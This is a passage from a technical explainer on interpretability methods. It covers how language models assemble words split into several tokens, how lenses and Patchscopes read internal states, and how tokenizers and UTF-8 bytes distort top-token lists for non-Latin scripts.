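ψ = [δ(q, 0) + Σ ± δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n)

The sum covers every position t in the sequence and the two tokens before it (i = −1 and −2). A term is added if the forgotten token belongs to the sequence and subtracted if it comes before the sequence starts. For "patrolling", n is 2 and there are five terms. The score rises if the state at "rolling" loses "rolling" and "pat", and falls if the state at either position loses the words before "patrolling". A high score therefore marks a sequence whose own tokens become harder to read from the states while the tokens before it stay readable.

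In a passage about the jazz pianist Thelonious Monk, "dramatic" scored 0.58 and "twists" 0.56, while the meaningless string ", and fast whole" scored 0.02. But the score is a poor way to list a model's words. When applied to 500 Wikipedia articles, it recovered about 1,800 sequences from Llama-2-7b, of which 44.9% were split words or names. It found fewer than 2% of the split words and names in the text. For Llama-3-8b, only 5% of the recovered sequences were split words or names, perhaps because its vocabulary is four times as large, so fewer words are split.

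Erasure is also indirect evidence. If a probe fails, the piece is no longer where that probe can read it, but the failure doesn't show what replaced it.

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) looked for the whole word in the model's hidden states. They took words that have their own token, split them artificially ("cats" into "ca" and "ts"), and compared the hidden state at the last piece with the model's input embeddings. They used input embeddings because they wanted to identify the current word, and the unembedding matrix is for predicting the next one. At layer 15 of Llama2-7B, the nearest embedding was that of the original word in more than 80% of cases.

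Words that the tokenizer already splits have no single embedding to compare with, so Kaplan and colleagues used Patchscopes. They prompted the model to repeat a word twice, with the vector of the word's last token in place of the word itself. Llama2-7B wrote out the complete word in 64% of cases with vectors from layers 5 to 7. Most words became recoverable after three to five layers, though some took as many as 15. The model recovered 77.4% of the words from at least one layer.

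Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the missing 22.6% may not be in the model's internal lexicon. That is possible, but a word can also fail the test for other reasons. The model has to form the word at its last token, use a vector from a middle layer as if it were an ordinary input, and then spell the word out correctly. The test can't distinguish a failure at the second or third step from a failure to form the word at all.

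Success is ambiguous too, since a vector that stored "pat" and "rolling" separately might also let the model write both pieces. Feucht and colleagues found that the pieces become hard to read at the same kind of position where Kaplan and colleagues recovered whole words, which counts against that explanation.

Removing the assembled word gives better evidence that models use it. Kaplan and colleagues split country names in two, asked for each country's capital, and then deleted the MLP outputs that projected to the country's full name, which occurred in only about 5% of layers. Accuracy fell from 88% to 41%, but only to 74% when they deleted the same number of randomly chosen MLP outputs.

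### Evidence from newer models

These two studies date from 2024 and used models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. Later work has reached the same general finding with other methods.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, tested twelve models from eight families. They fed each model a word as a single token and again as an artificial split, then measured how similar the two states were near the end of the network. In Llama2-7B, the top next-token prediction matched the one for the uncut word 78% of the time among the fifth of splits with the highest similarity, but only 24% of the time among the lowest fifth. For example, "ad" plus "vanced" worked almost as well as "advanced", with predictions such as "technology". After "advance" plus "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently treating the "d" as the start of a new word.

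To find where the pieces combine, Busigin and Pinter used activation patching, which copies internal states from one run into another. They paired a split that worked, "po" plus "or", with one that didn't, "err" plus "or". Both end in the same token, so any difference must come from the first piece. Copying one early layer's attention output from the successful run into the failed one closed 53% of the gap between them. When the pair shared its first piece instead ("folder" and "food", both beginning with "fo"), copying the attention output did almost nothing, and copying the MLP output closed 53% of the gap. So attention seems to bring in the earlier piece, and the MLP seems to combine it with the last one.

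All twelve models had this division of labor, but the depth varied. Models that encode relative positions by rotating vectors, as most current models do, needed one to five layers. Models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position needed five to ten.

Busigin and Pinter also scaled the MLP output up and down and found that the similarity changed smoothly. They conclude that the MLP doesn't retrieve words from a discrete store. That conclusion seems too strong, because shrinking the output of a lookup would also weaken its effect gradually. In any case, Kaplan and colleagues describe their lexicon as "soft", with several vectors combining to form a word. If either account is roughly right, many neurons contribute to each word, and a neuron devoted to "patrolling" alone may be rare.

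Busigin and Pinter needed a single-token version of each word for comparison, so they couldn't test words like "patrolling" that the tokenizer always splits. Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) tested such words in *Defragmenting Language Models*, applying Kaplan and colleagues' method to Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and TinyAya in 14 languages. They found that models often assemble a word in stages. Given "Layla" as "L", "ay" and "la", the model had assembled "Lay" at the second piece after one layer and "Layla" at the third after five. Their results also suggest that assembly depends on model size and on how much of a language the model saw in training, so the 22.6% from Llama2-7B on English text may not hold for other models or languages.

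### What an unreadable list means

A model can therefore represent a whole word as a direction that matches no single token in its vocabulary, so an unreadable list of tokens doesn't show that the concept is absent.

Top tokens that make no sense don't show that there is a hidden concept, either. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, a fitted lens that estimates which tokens a state makes the model more likely to write, now or later. At some positions, its top tokens made no sense to Gurnee and colleagues, who couldn't tell whether these were noise, concepts without a single-token name, or content they had failed to recognize.

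A fragment that looks like a word can be more misleading than gibberish, because the reader has no reason to suspect a problem. At one point in a transcript about blackmail, the Jacobian lens's top entries included "black" and "ext". A reader who saw only that list could easily take "black" for a color.

### Scoring the pieces in order

If a researcher already has a candidate word in mind, the simplest remedy is to score its pieces one at a time, supplying the earlier pieces as input. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, did this to compare possible answers in different languages at intermediate layers. For a word with pieces x₁ to x_k, the probability at layer ℓ is

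P_ℓ(word) = Π softmax(U h_j)[x_j], for j = 1 to k

Here U is the unembedding matrix (with the final normalization left out) and h_j is the layer-ℓ state just before piece j, with the earlier pieces already in the text. The paper's printed formula uses the same state for every piece, which looks like a slip, since the accompanying text describes feeding in the earlier pieces. If "pat" has a probability of 4% based on the state before the word, and "rolling" has a probability of 50% based on the state after "pat", then "patrolling" has a probability of 2%.

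This method needs no training, but it requires a list of candidates and extra computation for each one. Every extra token multiplies the result by a number below one, which puts long words at a disadvantage, so Lim and colleagues adjust for length. Also, only the first factor comes from the state the researcher wants to read. Once "pat" is in the text, a high probability for "rolling" may reflect little more than the model's ability to finish the word.

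The method can't be applied to a neuron's weights alone. A neuron's output vector is the same before and after "pat", and without a text there is no second state to project. Scoring both pieces on the same vector would ignore their order, just as adding the rows does. The softmax also requires a complete state with a realistic scale, which a single output vector doesn't provide. A researcher could switch the neuron on during a run and see whether "patrolling" becomes more likely, but that would measure the neuron's effect in only one text.

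### Generating a description

Patchscopes needs no candidate list, since the model can write any word it can spell. The method also works on any vector of the right size, including a neuron's output vector.

The drawback is that the model tends to write something plausible whatever the vector contains. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026), which Gong and colleagues cite, found that familiar word associations can override the information in the inserted vector. A fluent answer alone doesn't show whether this has happened. The technique also depends on the model following the prompt. Mehta and colleagues recovered fewer useful words from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model than its size would suggest. They suspect the cause is the model's tendency to start writing out its reasoning instead of repeating the word.

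### Matching against stored text

In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) replace the vocabulary with a library of examples. They ran a language model over about three million image captions and stored its states for individual tokens at eight layers, keeping up to 20 examples of each token. To read a new vector, they find the most similar stored states and return the words and sentences those states came from. If the best match is a piece of a word, they can join it to its neighboring tokens, as they did with "b", "elf" and "ry" to get "belfry". This should work best where detokenization has already happened, because the stored state at "ry" then represents the whole word.

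Krojer and colleagues built LatentLens for models that process images as well as text, and they tested it on the vectors that represent image patches. Across 15 such models, a judge model found at least one suitable description among the top five for 68% of patches, compared with 24% for the logit lens. Image patches aren't split words, so these results don't show how often LatentLens would recover "patrolling". The researchers also didn't test whether the descriptions match anything that affects the model's output.

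A library can introduce its own errors. In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues reported that in some models, a few stored states were the nearest match for most patches regardless of the image. Rescaling each dimension separately fixed this. The library also has a vocabulary limit, though a much looser one, because a concept that never appears in the captions can't be matched.

### Building a direction for each word

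Gurnee and colleagues extended their own approach to longer words in an appendix. The Jacobian lens has one direction per token, and applying it to a word with several tokens is awkward because the model has to write the first piece before it can write the second. Their "template lens" gets a direction from examples instead. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had the model Claude write short passages that lead up to the word and stop just before it. They averaged the states at the end of those passages and computed

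t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

Here μ_w is the average state before word w, μ is the average over all the passages, and Σ is the covariance of the states. Subtracting μ removes what the passages have in common. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ gives less weight to directions in which states vary a lot, and the small constant λ keeps the calculation stable. The result is a direction that separates contexts where the model is about to write w from contexts where it isn't.

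On the blackmail transcript, the template lens returned "blackmail" itself. On 126 prompts that require the model to infer an unstated intermediate concept, the Jacobian lens became much less accurate as the concept's name grew from one token to four, while the template lens's accuracy stayed about the same. When the researchers replaced the template lens's direction for "Tchaikovsky" with its direction for "Beethoven" in a question about the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model's answer changed from "Russian" to "German". Swapping the Jacobian lens directions for the names' first tokens, "tch" and "beeth", did not have this effect.

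Gurnee and colleagues report several faults in the template lens. In early layers, it sometimes shows the final answer before the intermediate concept, and some words rank highly on apparently unrelated texts. At the last layer, the word the model wrote next was in the top ten only 67% of the time, even though the researchers counted only words on the list.

Longer phrases are too numerous to list in advance, so Gurnee and colleagues built an "oracle lens" by training two more models. One converts any phrase into an estimated template direction, and the other proposes phrases whose directions add up to roughly the state. For code that changes a dictionary while looping over it, the oracle lens produced "delete keys while iterating", which is much more informative than a list of separate tokens. Its phrases accounted for 31% of the variance in the states, after a rescaling like the one in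 the formula above.

### Concept Lens

Gong and colleagues' method, Concept Lens, generates a list of candidates for each prompt. In one example, the prompt describes the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the model presumably identifies "black hole" as an intermediate step. At layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, the Jacobian lens ranks "black" eighth.

Concept Lens takes "black" and other tokens from the lens's ranking as possible beginnings and has the model complete each one, with the original prompt as context. It places each candidate in a fixed text that tells the model to remember the concept and continues with a neutral sentence about Paris. It takes the model's states over that sentence and subtracts what they normally contain to get a direction for the candidate. It then converts this direction to the layer under study and ranks the candidate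 alongside ordinary tokens by how well each matches the original state.

The completion step could produce "black hole" from the prompt alone, so evidence about what the state contains has to come from the ranking. Gong and colleagues tested whether the ranking depends on the state by keeping the candidates and their directions fixed and swapping in a state from a different prompt. The ranking shifted toward that prompt's concept.

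They tested the method on five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, using 2,400 prompts with an unstated intermediate concept. A prompt counted as a success if the concept reached the top ten at any layer in a middle band (Rank@10). They used the Jacobian lens and R-lens, a revision of the Jacobian lens designed to work better in early layers, to supply the first pieces. The table gives averages over the five models.

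| Method | Concept was among the candidates | Rank@10 | Rank@10 with the concept always added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens with Jacobian lens | 43.5% | 36.6% | 89.0% |
| Concept Lens with R-lens | 61.7% | 54.5% | 89.9% |
| Template lens | 25.7% | 21.7% | 74.0% |

The Rank@10 scores of 36.6% and 54.5%, against 21.7% for the template lens, depend heavily on the choice of candidates. Gong and colleagues had expanded the template lens's fixed list to 38,400 concepts, but it still contained only 25.7% of the targets, so the lens could not have scored higher than that. When the target was among the candidates, all three methods ranked it in the top ten 84% to 88% of the time. The last column is a fairer test of ranking, and Concept Lens leads by about 15 points there. Its main weakness is that it often fails to propose the right concept.

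These scores are also based on the assumption that the model represents the concept the prompt was written to require. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that it may not, in which case the lens would be correct not to show that concept.

### Cost

The amount of preparation the methods need differs enormously. The LatentLens figures come from Krojer and colleagues, and those for the last three methods come from Gong and colleagues.

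| Method | Source of candidate words | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring pieces in order | Researcher's list | None |
| Patchscopes | Model's own text | Little beyond a prompt |
| LatentLens | Stored captions | About 13 hours and 26 GB per language model; 250 MB with 1% of the captions |
| Template lens | Fixed list | 20–30 hours on an A100 (a data-center GPU), plus $1,500–$2,000 for generated passages |
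| Oracle lens | A trained model | An estimated 2,000–4,000 A100-hours for one layer |
| Concept Lens | Completions of a lens's top tokens | 0.1 A100-hours for all 52 layers tested of a 27-billion-parameter model, if a lens already exists |

LatentLens loses little accuracy with the smaller library. In a comparison on three models, it found suitable descriptions for 67% of patches with 1% of the captions and 72% with all of them. Concept Lens needs little setup partly because it does more of its work at reading time, though Gong and colleagues report that it reads all 52 layers in about four seconds.

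### Using these methods on neurons

Researchers designed most of these methods to read states, and a neuron's output vector is only one small contribution to a state. Concept Lens, for example, relies on the prompt to complete its candidates, but a neuron has no prompt. Patchscopes did work on neurons' output vectors in the ROTATE tests, where the vectors were greatly enlarged.

Template directions might also work. The dot product of a neuron's output vector with the template direction for "patrolling" at the same layer would estimate how far the neuron pushes the state toward contexts where that word comes next. This would keep much of the simplicity of vocabulary projection, but it would require building the template first.

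Another option is to add a row for the missing word to the unembedding matrix. Kaplan and colleagues did this to shorten the model's inputs and outputs. They took the state from the earliest layer where Patchscopes recovered the word, converted it to that matrix's coordinates with a map fitted on existing tokens, and then briefly trained only the new rows. On Arabic Wikipedia text, Llama2-7B then predicted the new whole-word tokens correctly 40.2% of the time, compared with 41.3% for the original model's predictions of the first pieces of the same words.

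With a row like that, "patrolling" could appear in a neuron's top-token list. A high score would be a good reason to test the neuron further, but a low score would be harder to interpret. During its original training, the model could produce "patrolling" only as "pat" followed by "rolling", and a neuron that helps predict either token might not point toward the new row.

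## Non-Latin scripts and characters split into bytes

"Pat" and "rolling" are poor clues to "patrolling", but an English speaker can at least read them. In many non-Latin scripts, a token can be smaller than a single letter, so a top-token list may include entries that even a fluent reader of the language can't read.

### Characters as bytes

Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. Programmers usually write a byte as two hexadecimal digits, from 00 to FF. UTF-8 is the standard way to turn characters into bytes. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) reports that 98.5% of websites use it.

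UTF-8 uses one byte for each of the 128 ASCII characters, which include unaccented Latin letters, digits and common punctuation. Most Greek, Cyrillic, Hebrew, Arabic and accented Latin letters take two bytes. Most characters in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Devanagari, the script of Hindi, take three.

The Devanagari letter न (na), for example, is E0 A4 A8. The Hindi word for water, पानी (pānī), has four characters, because Unicode counts vowel signs separately:

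| Character | प (p) | ा (long a) | न (n) | ी (long i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes | E0 A4 AA | E0 A4 BE | E0 A4 A8 | E0 A5 80 |

That makes twelve bytes, compared with five for "water". All four characters start with E0, but so do the letters of Bengali, Tamil, Thai and at least nine other scripts. How much a reader can learn from a fragment depends on which bytes it contains:

| Bytes in the reading | What they could belong to |
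|---|---|
| E0 | Any of 2,048 code positions in more than a dozen scripts |
| E0 A4 | Any of 64 code positions, all in Devanagari |
| A8 | The end of न, the end of the French letter "è", the middle of many Punjabi letters, and much else |
| E0 A4 A8 | Only न |

If E0 appears at the top of a neuron's list, it identifies neither the word nor the script. The sequence E0 A4 identifies the script as Devanagari, but not the language, since Marathi, Nepali and Sanskrit all use it.

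### From bytes to tokens

Most current tokenizers build their vocabularies by byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE starts with a small set of units, then repeatedly adds the most frequent pair of neighboring units in a training text as a new token until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. In byte-level BPE, the starting units are the 256 possible bytes, so the tokenizer can encode any text. If the training text contains plenty of Hindi, the bytes E0 and A4 soon merge, then E0 A4 merges with A8, and eventually whole words become tokens. If it contains too little Hindi, merging stops while the Hindi tokens are still fragments.

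Firestone and colleagues classify the vocabularies of GPT-2, later OpenAI models, Qwen and Llama 3 as byte-level. Llama 2 and the first three generations of Gemma instead use byte fallback, in which every ordinary token consists of complete characters and the tokenizer uses single-byte tokens only for characters that have no token.

A byte-level token can also span two characters. Firestone and colleagues show that cl100k_base, an OpenAI vocabulary from the GPT-4 era, splits the Sanskrit phrase अग्निमीळे ("I praise Agni") into twelve tokens. One of them holds a complete joining sign plus the first two bytes of न, and the next holds only the last byte of न, A8.

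Software often displays such fragments as "�", which makes different fragments look identical. The raw vocabulary files can be even more misleading. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (Shravan, 2026) explains that GPT-2-style tokenizers represent every byte by a printable character, so the three bytes of न appear as "à", "¤" and "¨". Someone who saw this "à" in a top-token list could easily mistake it for the French word.

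### What tokenizers can do with पानी

Many tokenizers cut text into chunks before merging anything, and no token can cross a chunk boundary. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) points out that GPT-2's rule treats Indic vowel signs as non-letters and splits words at them. GPT-2 cuts पानी, which contains two vowel signs, into four chunks, so no amount of Hindi training text could have given it a token for the whole word.

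*Egalitarian Language Representation in Language Models* (2024) found that the rules of GPT-4 and Llama 3 also break up Hindi, Tamil and Sinhala words. These rules let one sign join the letter after it, which is why the joining sign and part of न share a token in the Sanskrit example. They split पानी into प, ान and ी, so the word takes at least three tokens.

Some newer tokenizers don't have this restriction. Shravan modified o200k_base, the vocabulary behind OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, but kept its chunking rule. The modified tokenizer encodes विद्यालय ("school"), which has two vowel signs and a joining sign, as one token. The rule therefore allows whole Hindi words as single tokens, although a word still has to be common enough to get one.

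Gemma 4 splits text only at spaces. In the *gemma4:e4b-mlx* copy of its tokenizer file from Ollama, the Hindi word है ("is") is entry 820, two places before "your". The vocabulary also has early entries for में ("in") and for प at the start of a word.

The number of tokens per word gives a better idea of how often a language's words survive intact. Shravan measured it on the same 2,009 sentences in each language:

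| Tokenizer | English | Hindi | Bengali | Tamil | Odia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.24 | 1.39 | 1.68 | 2.36 | 4.83 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.33 | 3.15 | 6.79 |
| Mistral's Tekken | 1.27 | 1.94 | 2.92 | 3.59 | 18.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.26 | 4.75 | 7.10 | 10.00 | 13.60 |
| Llama 3.1 | 1.24 | 2.67 | 7.99 | 12.28 | 16.78 |

The Gemma 3 figures should roughly hold for Gemma 4, because the two generations share a merge structure, according to *Gemma 3 tokenizer vocabulary, as reviewable text (.spm)*. The English column barely changes between tokenizers, but the Odia column varies by a factor of almost four. A researcher who has only looked at English lists would have no reason to expect the choice of model to matter so much.

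Even when a tokenizer uses few tokens per word, the pieces may not make sense. *MorphTok* (2025) gives the example of खुलता ("opens"), which BPE splits into खु (no meaning) and लता ("climber"). A Hindi speaker who saw लता in a top-token list would probably think of climbing plants.

### One experiment, two tokenizers

In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) had to deal with this problem when they studied how models convert words from one script to another. One figure shows logit-lens readings at each layer as a model rewrites the Malayalam word for "tiger" in Devanagari. Latin-script pieces such as "ka" and "va" appear in the middle and upper layers, before the Devanagari characters.

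This figure uses Llama-2-13B, an old model by 2026, although most of the paper's experiments use newer ones. According to a footnote, Llama 2 was chosen because it has single tokens for Devanagari characters, whereas Llama 3 splits them into byte-level pieces that would make the figure hard to read. Latin letters stay readable under either tokenizer, so a Llama 3 version would still show the Latin stage clearly while much of the Devanagari stage turned into fragments. A reader might well conclude from it that the model worked mostly in Latin script.

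The footnote slightly overstates the difference. Hindi words average about 13 bytes in a large text collection that Shravan assembled, and Llama 3.1 uses 2.67 tokens per Hindi word. Its typical token therefore holds around five bytes, so many of its tokens must contain at least one complete character. Llama 2 needs four tokens for पानी if it uses one per character, so Llama 3 may well be more efficient in Hindi. Its readings are still harder to interpret, since a token that crosses a character boundary can save space but be useless to a human reader.

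Llama 2's advantage doesn't extend to every Indic script. *Paramanu* (2024) shows Llama 2's tokenizer splitting Bengali text into single bytes, beginning with E0, A6 and AD, which together encode the letter ভ. So the same model can give readable lists in Hindi but unreadable ones in Bengali.

### How much training byte tokens get

An unreadable entry in a list might also be an under-trained token, in which case its score means little. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, investigated whether byte tokens are under-trained. They ran the tokenizer of Qwen3.8, a 2026 model with a vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens, on 540 MB of public text in 33 languages. Qwen hasn't published its training mixture, so they weighted the token counts by six plausible mixtures.

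| Single-byte tokens in Qwen3.8 | Estimated share of all tokens |
|---|---|
| 128 ASCII bytes | About 18–22% |
| 115 other bytes that valid text can contain | 0.15–0.27% in most mixtures; 0.66% with more text in less common languages |
| 13 bytes that valid UTF-8 never contains | 0% |

The ASCII bytes are common because they include digits and punctuation marks. The 115 others occur only when the tokenizer splits a character.

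The researchers checked the counts against the weights of four models. Embedding rows that a model never uses in training stay close to their initial length or shrink. In all four models, exactly the 13 impossible bytes had embedding vectors far shorter than the trained ones. Any of those 13 in a top-token list is almost certainly noise. The other byte tokens were trained. If Qwen3.8 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, the published figure for Qwen3, the median byte among the 115 appeared roughly 680 million times.

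In Chinese text, 82% to 86% of the splits into bytes involve rare characters with no token of their own. Zhang and colleagues infer that the bytes' vectors represent something like "the second byte of an uncommon Chinese character". They didn't test this directly, but it fits the counts. So in Qwen3.8, a non-ASCII byte near the top of a neuron's list may be more likely to come from a rare Chinese character or an emoji than from Hindi, where such bytes make up only 0.12% of tokens.

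The byte is also unlikely to be E0, which is one of the rarest legal bytes in Qwen3.8, presumably because it nearly always merges with the bytes after it. About 88% of the non-ASCII byte tokens are bytes like A8, which can't begin a character, and these usually narrow down the possibilities even less.

How often a language breaks into bytes depends on the vocabulary:

| Non-ASCII byte tokens, share of all tokens | Qwen3.8 | MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | MiniCPM5-2B |
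|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.003% | 0.004% | 0.033% |
| Hindi | 0.12% | 4.76% | 8.41% |
| Thai | 0.063% | 13.4% | 0.29% |
| Bengali | 1.56% | 17.6% | 46.0% |
| Amharic | 45.1% | 88.3% | 88.7% |

Thai shows most clearly that a larger vocabulary does not always cover a script better. MiniCPM5-2B has a much smaller vocabulary than MiniMax-M3.1-Flash and splits characters into bytes more often in most of the other scripts, but it covers Thai well and MiniMax does not.

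These percentages understate the problem for anyone reading top-token lists because they count only single-byte tokens. They leave out two-byte fragments like E0 A4 and tokens that contain one whole character and part of another.

Even a well-covered language can have gaps. Korean has the highest rate of splitting among the major languages in Qwen3.8, at 1.3%, mostly because some syllables have no token. One of them is 피, the Korean word for "blood". A neuron that promoted the concept of blood could have "blood" and the Chinese 血 in its list, but the Korean word could appear only as bytes or inside a longer token.

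### How many entries each script has

The number of vocabulary entries in each script affects a top-token list more directly than tokens per word, which measures how a tokenizer splits running text, because the list ranks every token in the vocabulary. Shravan counted the entries for nine Indic scripts in Tekken, which has 131,072 tokens. The last column below gives the expected number from each script in a list of 50 tokens picked at random from the whole vocabulary.

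| Script | Tokens in Tekken | Expected in a random list of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Devanagari | 1,569 | 0.60 |
| Bengali | 839 | 0.32 |
| Tamil | 539 | 0.21 |
| Gujarati | 204 | 0.08 |
| Odia | 0 | 0 |
| All nine Indic scripts | 5,202 | 1.98 |

More than 90% of random lists would contain no Gujarati, so its absence from one neuron's list is little evidence of anything. In a Tekken model, even a neuron devoted entirely to Odia would have no Odia letters in its top-token list, because Tekken splits Odia text into about one token per byte. In Shravan's tests, it turned 1.00 GB of Odia text into 984 million tokens.

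Shravan also reports that, of the 200,019 tokens in o200k_base, 15,872 are for Chinese characters, 6,401 for Korean, 4,937 for the Japanese syllabic scripts, 3,204 for Arabic and 1,561 for Thai. The paper describes removing the tokens of nine scripts, 38,345 in all, to reduce the vocabulary to 131,072, but that would leave 161,674. Either the removal covered more than those nine scripts or some of the counts are too low, so the counts need some caution.

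Top-token lists therefore consistently over-report languages that have many whole-word tokens. Suppose a neuron promotes the concept of water equally strongly in every language. English could take several places in the list, with "water", "Water", the same words with a leading space, and perhaps "waters". Chinese could take one with 水. Hindi gets a place only if the tokenizer has a token for पानी.

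If the vocabulary has no single token for पानी, the Hindi word for water, only pieces such as प could appear in the list. Like "pat", प begins too many other words to score highly for a neuron about water. The list would therefore suggest a neuron that responds mainly to English and a little to Chinese, even though we assumed it has no preference between languages.

The bias can change from one version of a model to the next. Qwen3.8's Hindi tokens average 6.1 bytes, so at 13 bytes per word, a Hindi word takes about two tokens, compared with 4.75 for Qwen3-8B. If Hindi words showed up more often in the newer model's neuron lists, the new vocabulary alone could explain it.

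### Tokens that several languages share

Even a readable token may not show which language the model is writing. The character 水 means "water" in both Chinese and Japanese, and each vocabulary uses the same row for it in both languages.

In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, Jinnai (2026) used the logit lens to check whether training a model to reason in Japanese had changed its intermediate layers or only its output. The test compared this model with Qwen-3 and a version of Qwen-3 with extra Japanese training, at the first token of their reasoning. Chinese and Japanese share so many characters that this limited what Jinnai could conclude, so the paper reported only how strongly each layer favored non-English over English tokens.

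In the last few layers, the Japanese-reasoning model moved toward non-English tokens, while the version with extra Japanese training moved toward English. In a manual inspection, the new model's tokens looked mostly Japanese from the early layers on, and the other two models' lists contained many Chinese tokens. But Jinnai acknowledges that the numbers can't establish that the model was working in Japanese rather than Chinese.

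Japanese also uses two syllabic scripts, hiragana and katakana, and a token in either is good evidence of Japanese. Jinnai used hiragana to identify Japanese in the models' written reasoning, where any Japanese passage of reasonable length contains some. A single Japanese token often contains no hiragana, so its absence doesn't show that a token is Chinese.

Languages written in Latin script have the same problem, although it is easier to overlook. In French, "pain" means bread and "chat" means cat, and in German, "gift" means poison. An English speaker who reads "chat" in a list will probably think of conversation without noticing that the word could be French. पानी means "water" in both Hindi and Nepali.

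Byte fragments are the most widely shared tokens, and early work treated this as an advantage. Wang, Cho and Gu (2020), in *Neural Machine Translation with Byte-Level Subwords*, trained a translation model on 58 languages and then adapted it to Sinhala, whose characters it had never seen. The model could reuse its vocabulary because it had already seen the bytes, and it translated better than a model trained on Sinhala alone. They also found that translation improved when an extra layer combined each token's vector with those of its neighbors, and that the gains were larger for byte-based vocabularies. This is a problem for vocabulary projection, which scores each fragment without its neighbors.

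### Possible corrections

One remedy is to stop reading individual tokens and compare whole scripts. Gurgurov and colleagues did this when they looked for attention heads that affect a model's choice of script. With z_t for the logit of token t, they computed

m = log Σ exp(z_t) over native-script tokens − log Σ exp(z_t) over Latin-script tokens

They then measured how m changed when they copied a head's output from one run into another. Measuring the change is sensible because a script with more tokens starts with a larger sum. If all tokens had equal scores, the sum for Tekken's Devanagari tokens would be 7.7 times the sum for its Gujarati tokens.

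A neuron's output vector allows no such before-and-after comparison. A researcher could use the average score per script instead, but averaging would hide a few strongly promoted words among hundreds of irrelevant tokens. Grouping by script also doesn't show which concept the neuron promotes, and it can't separate Hindi from Marathi because both use Devanagari. Gurgurov and colleagues define the groups by the character a token begins with, and a fragment like E0 A4 belongs to neither group if that definition is taken literally.

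Merging translations into one entry shortens a neuron's list while keeping the concept. If "water", "agua", 水 and पानी count as one entry, the variants of one English word no longer crowd out everything else. This requires a multilingual dictionary and a decision about how to treat words like "pain", which means "bread" in French.

Merging a language's tokens for a concept into one entry doesn't remove the advantage of well-covered languages, either. If the merged entry takes the highest token score and the scores are pure noise from a normal distribution, a language with six tokens for "water" would score about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean on average, while a language with one token would average at the mean. Averaging the six scores avoids that problem, but neither method can score a language that has no token for the word.

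Joining byte fragments back together works well on text the model has written, provided the software does so before decoding them. Firestone and colleagues prove that decoding tokens separately and then joining the results can produce different text from decoding the tokens together. In their Sanskrit example, splitting the twelve tokens after the fifth and decoding the two parts separately destroys the character न. Wang and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that recovers as many valid characters as possible from damaged byte sequences.

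The entries in a top-token list, however, are alternatives ranked by score, not a sequence. If E0 A4, AA and A8 appear in the same list, they could indicate प, न, both, or an "è" and something unrelated. As with "pat" and "rolling", a researcher who runs the model can supply E0 A4 as input and see which byte it predicts next, but can't tell from a neuron's weights alone which bytes belong together.

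Labeling the fragments would at least be easy, since UTF-8's rules are enough to replace "�" with "Devanagari, letter unknown" for E0 A4 and with "one of more than a dozen scripts" for E0. A lone A8 could be labeled only as part of some non-ASCII character.

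## Input and output matrices as different coordinate systems

A researcher would have to choose which matrix to read a neuron with even if the tokenizer had a whole-word token for every concept in every language. A model has an embedding row e_t and an unembedding row u_t for each token t. Both rows are the same size as a neuron's input and output vectors, so either matrix will produce a ranked list of tokens.

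In the first layers, the residual stream is mostly the embedding of the current token, so the dot product of an input vector with e_t estimates how strongly the neuron responds to t. In the last layers, the dot product of an output vector with u_t estimates how much the neuron promotes t. A neuron that fires on "New" and promotes "York" might have an input vector close to the embedding row of "New" and an output vector close to the unembedding row of "York". Neurons in the middle layers are harder to read because their inputs include the outputs of earlier blocks, and their own outputs go to later blocks as well as to the unembedding matrix.

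### Reading every weight in one space

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, proposed reading all of a model's weights through one vocabulary space, including input vectors and the weights of attention heads. Let x be a residual-stream vector, k a neuron's input vector, E the matrix whose columns are the token vectors, and E′ a matrix that undoes E, so that EE′ is the identity. Then

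x · k = (xE)(E′k)

Both factors have one number per token, and the first is the logit-lens reading of x. The argument is that if the first factor is readable, the second should be too, because the neuron's response is the product of the two factors at each token, summed over all tokens.

In practice, Dar and colleagues replaced E′ with the transpose of E, which amounts to scoring k against every token vector. The transpose undoes E exactly (up to scale) only if the token vectors spread evenly in all directions, and they don't. But people read only the top of the list, and a true inverse works badly when most of the list is missing. The researchers took random vectors and compared their true dot products with those recomputed from the highest-scoring tokens alone. The agreement was 0.83 for the transpose and 0.10 for the standard inverse, though the inverse did better on long lists.

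They also left out biases and normalization. They worked mostly with GPT-2 because they needed a model whose output layer is a single matrix.

Their evidence is mixed. A neuron's input and output vectors shared more top tokens than randomly paired vectors did, but only about 5% of GPT-2 Medium's neurons had vectors that shared at least 15% of their top 100 tokens. On 60 movie reviews, the top tokens of the most active weights overlapped more with those of the layer's actual state than with those of a random state. After the researchers trained a smaller GPT-2 to classify reviews as positive or negative, the changes in its input vectors often projected to words like "masterpiece" and "incompetence", but the changes in its output vectors did not. One likely reason is that this model fed a two-way classifier instead of the unembedding matrix, so its output vectors no longer had to correspond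 to tokens.

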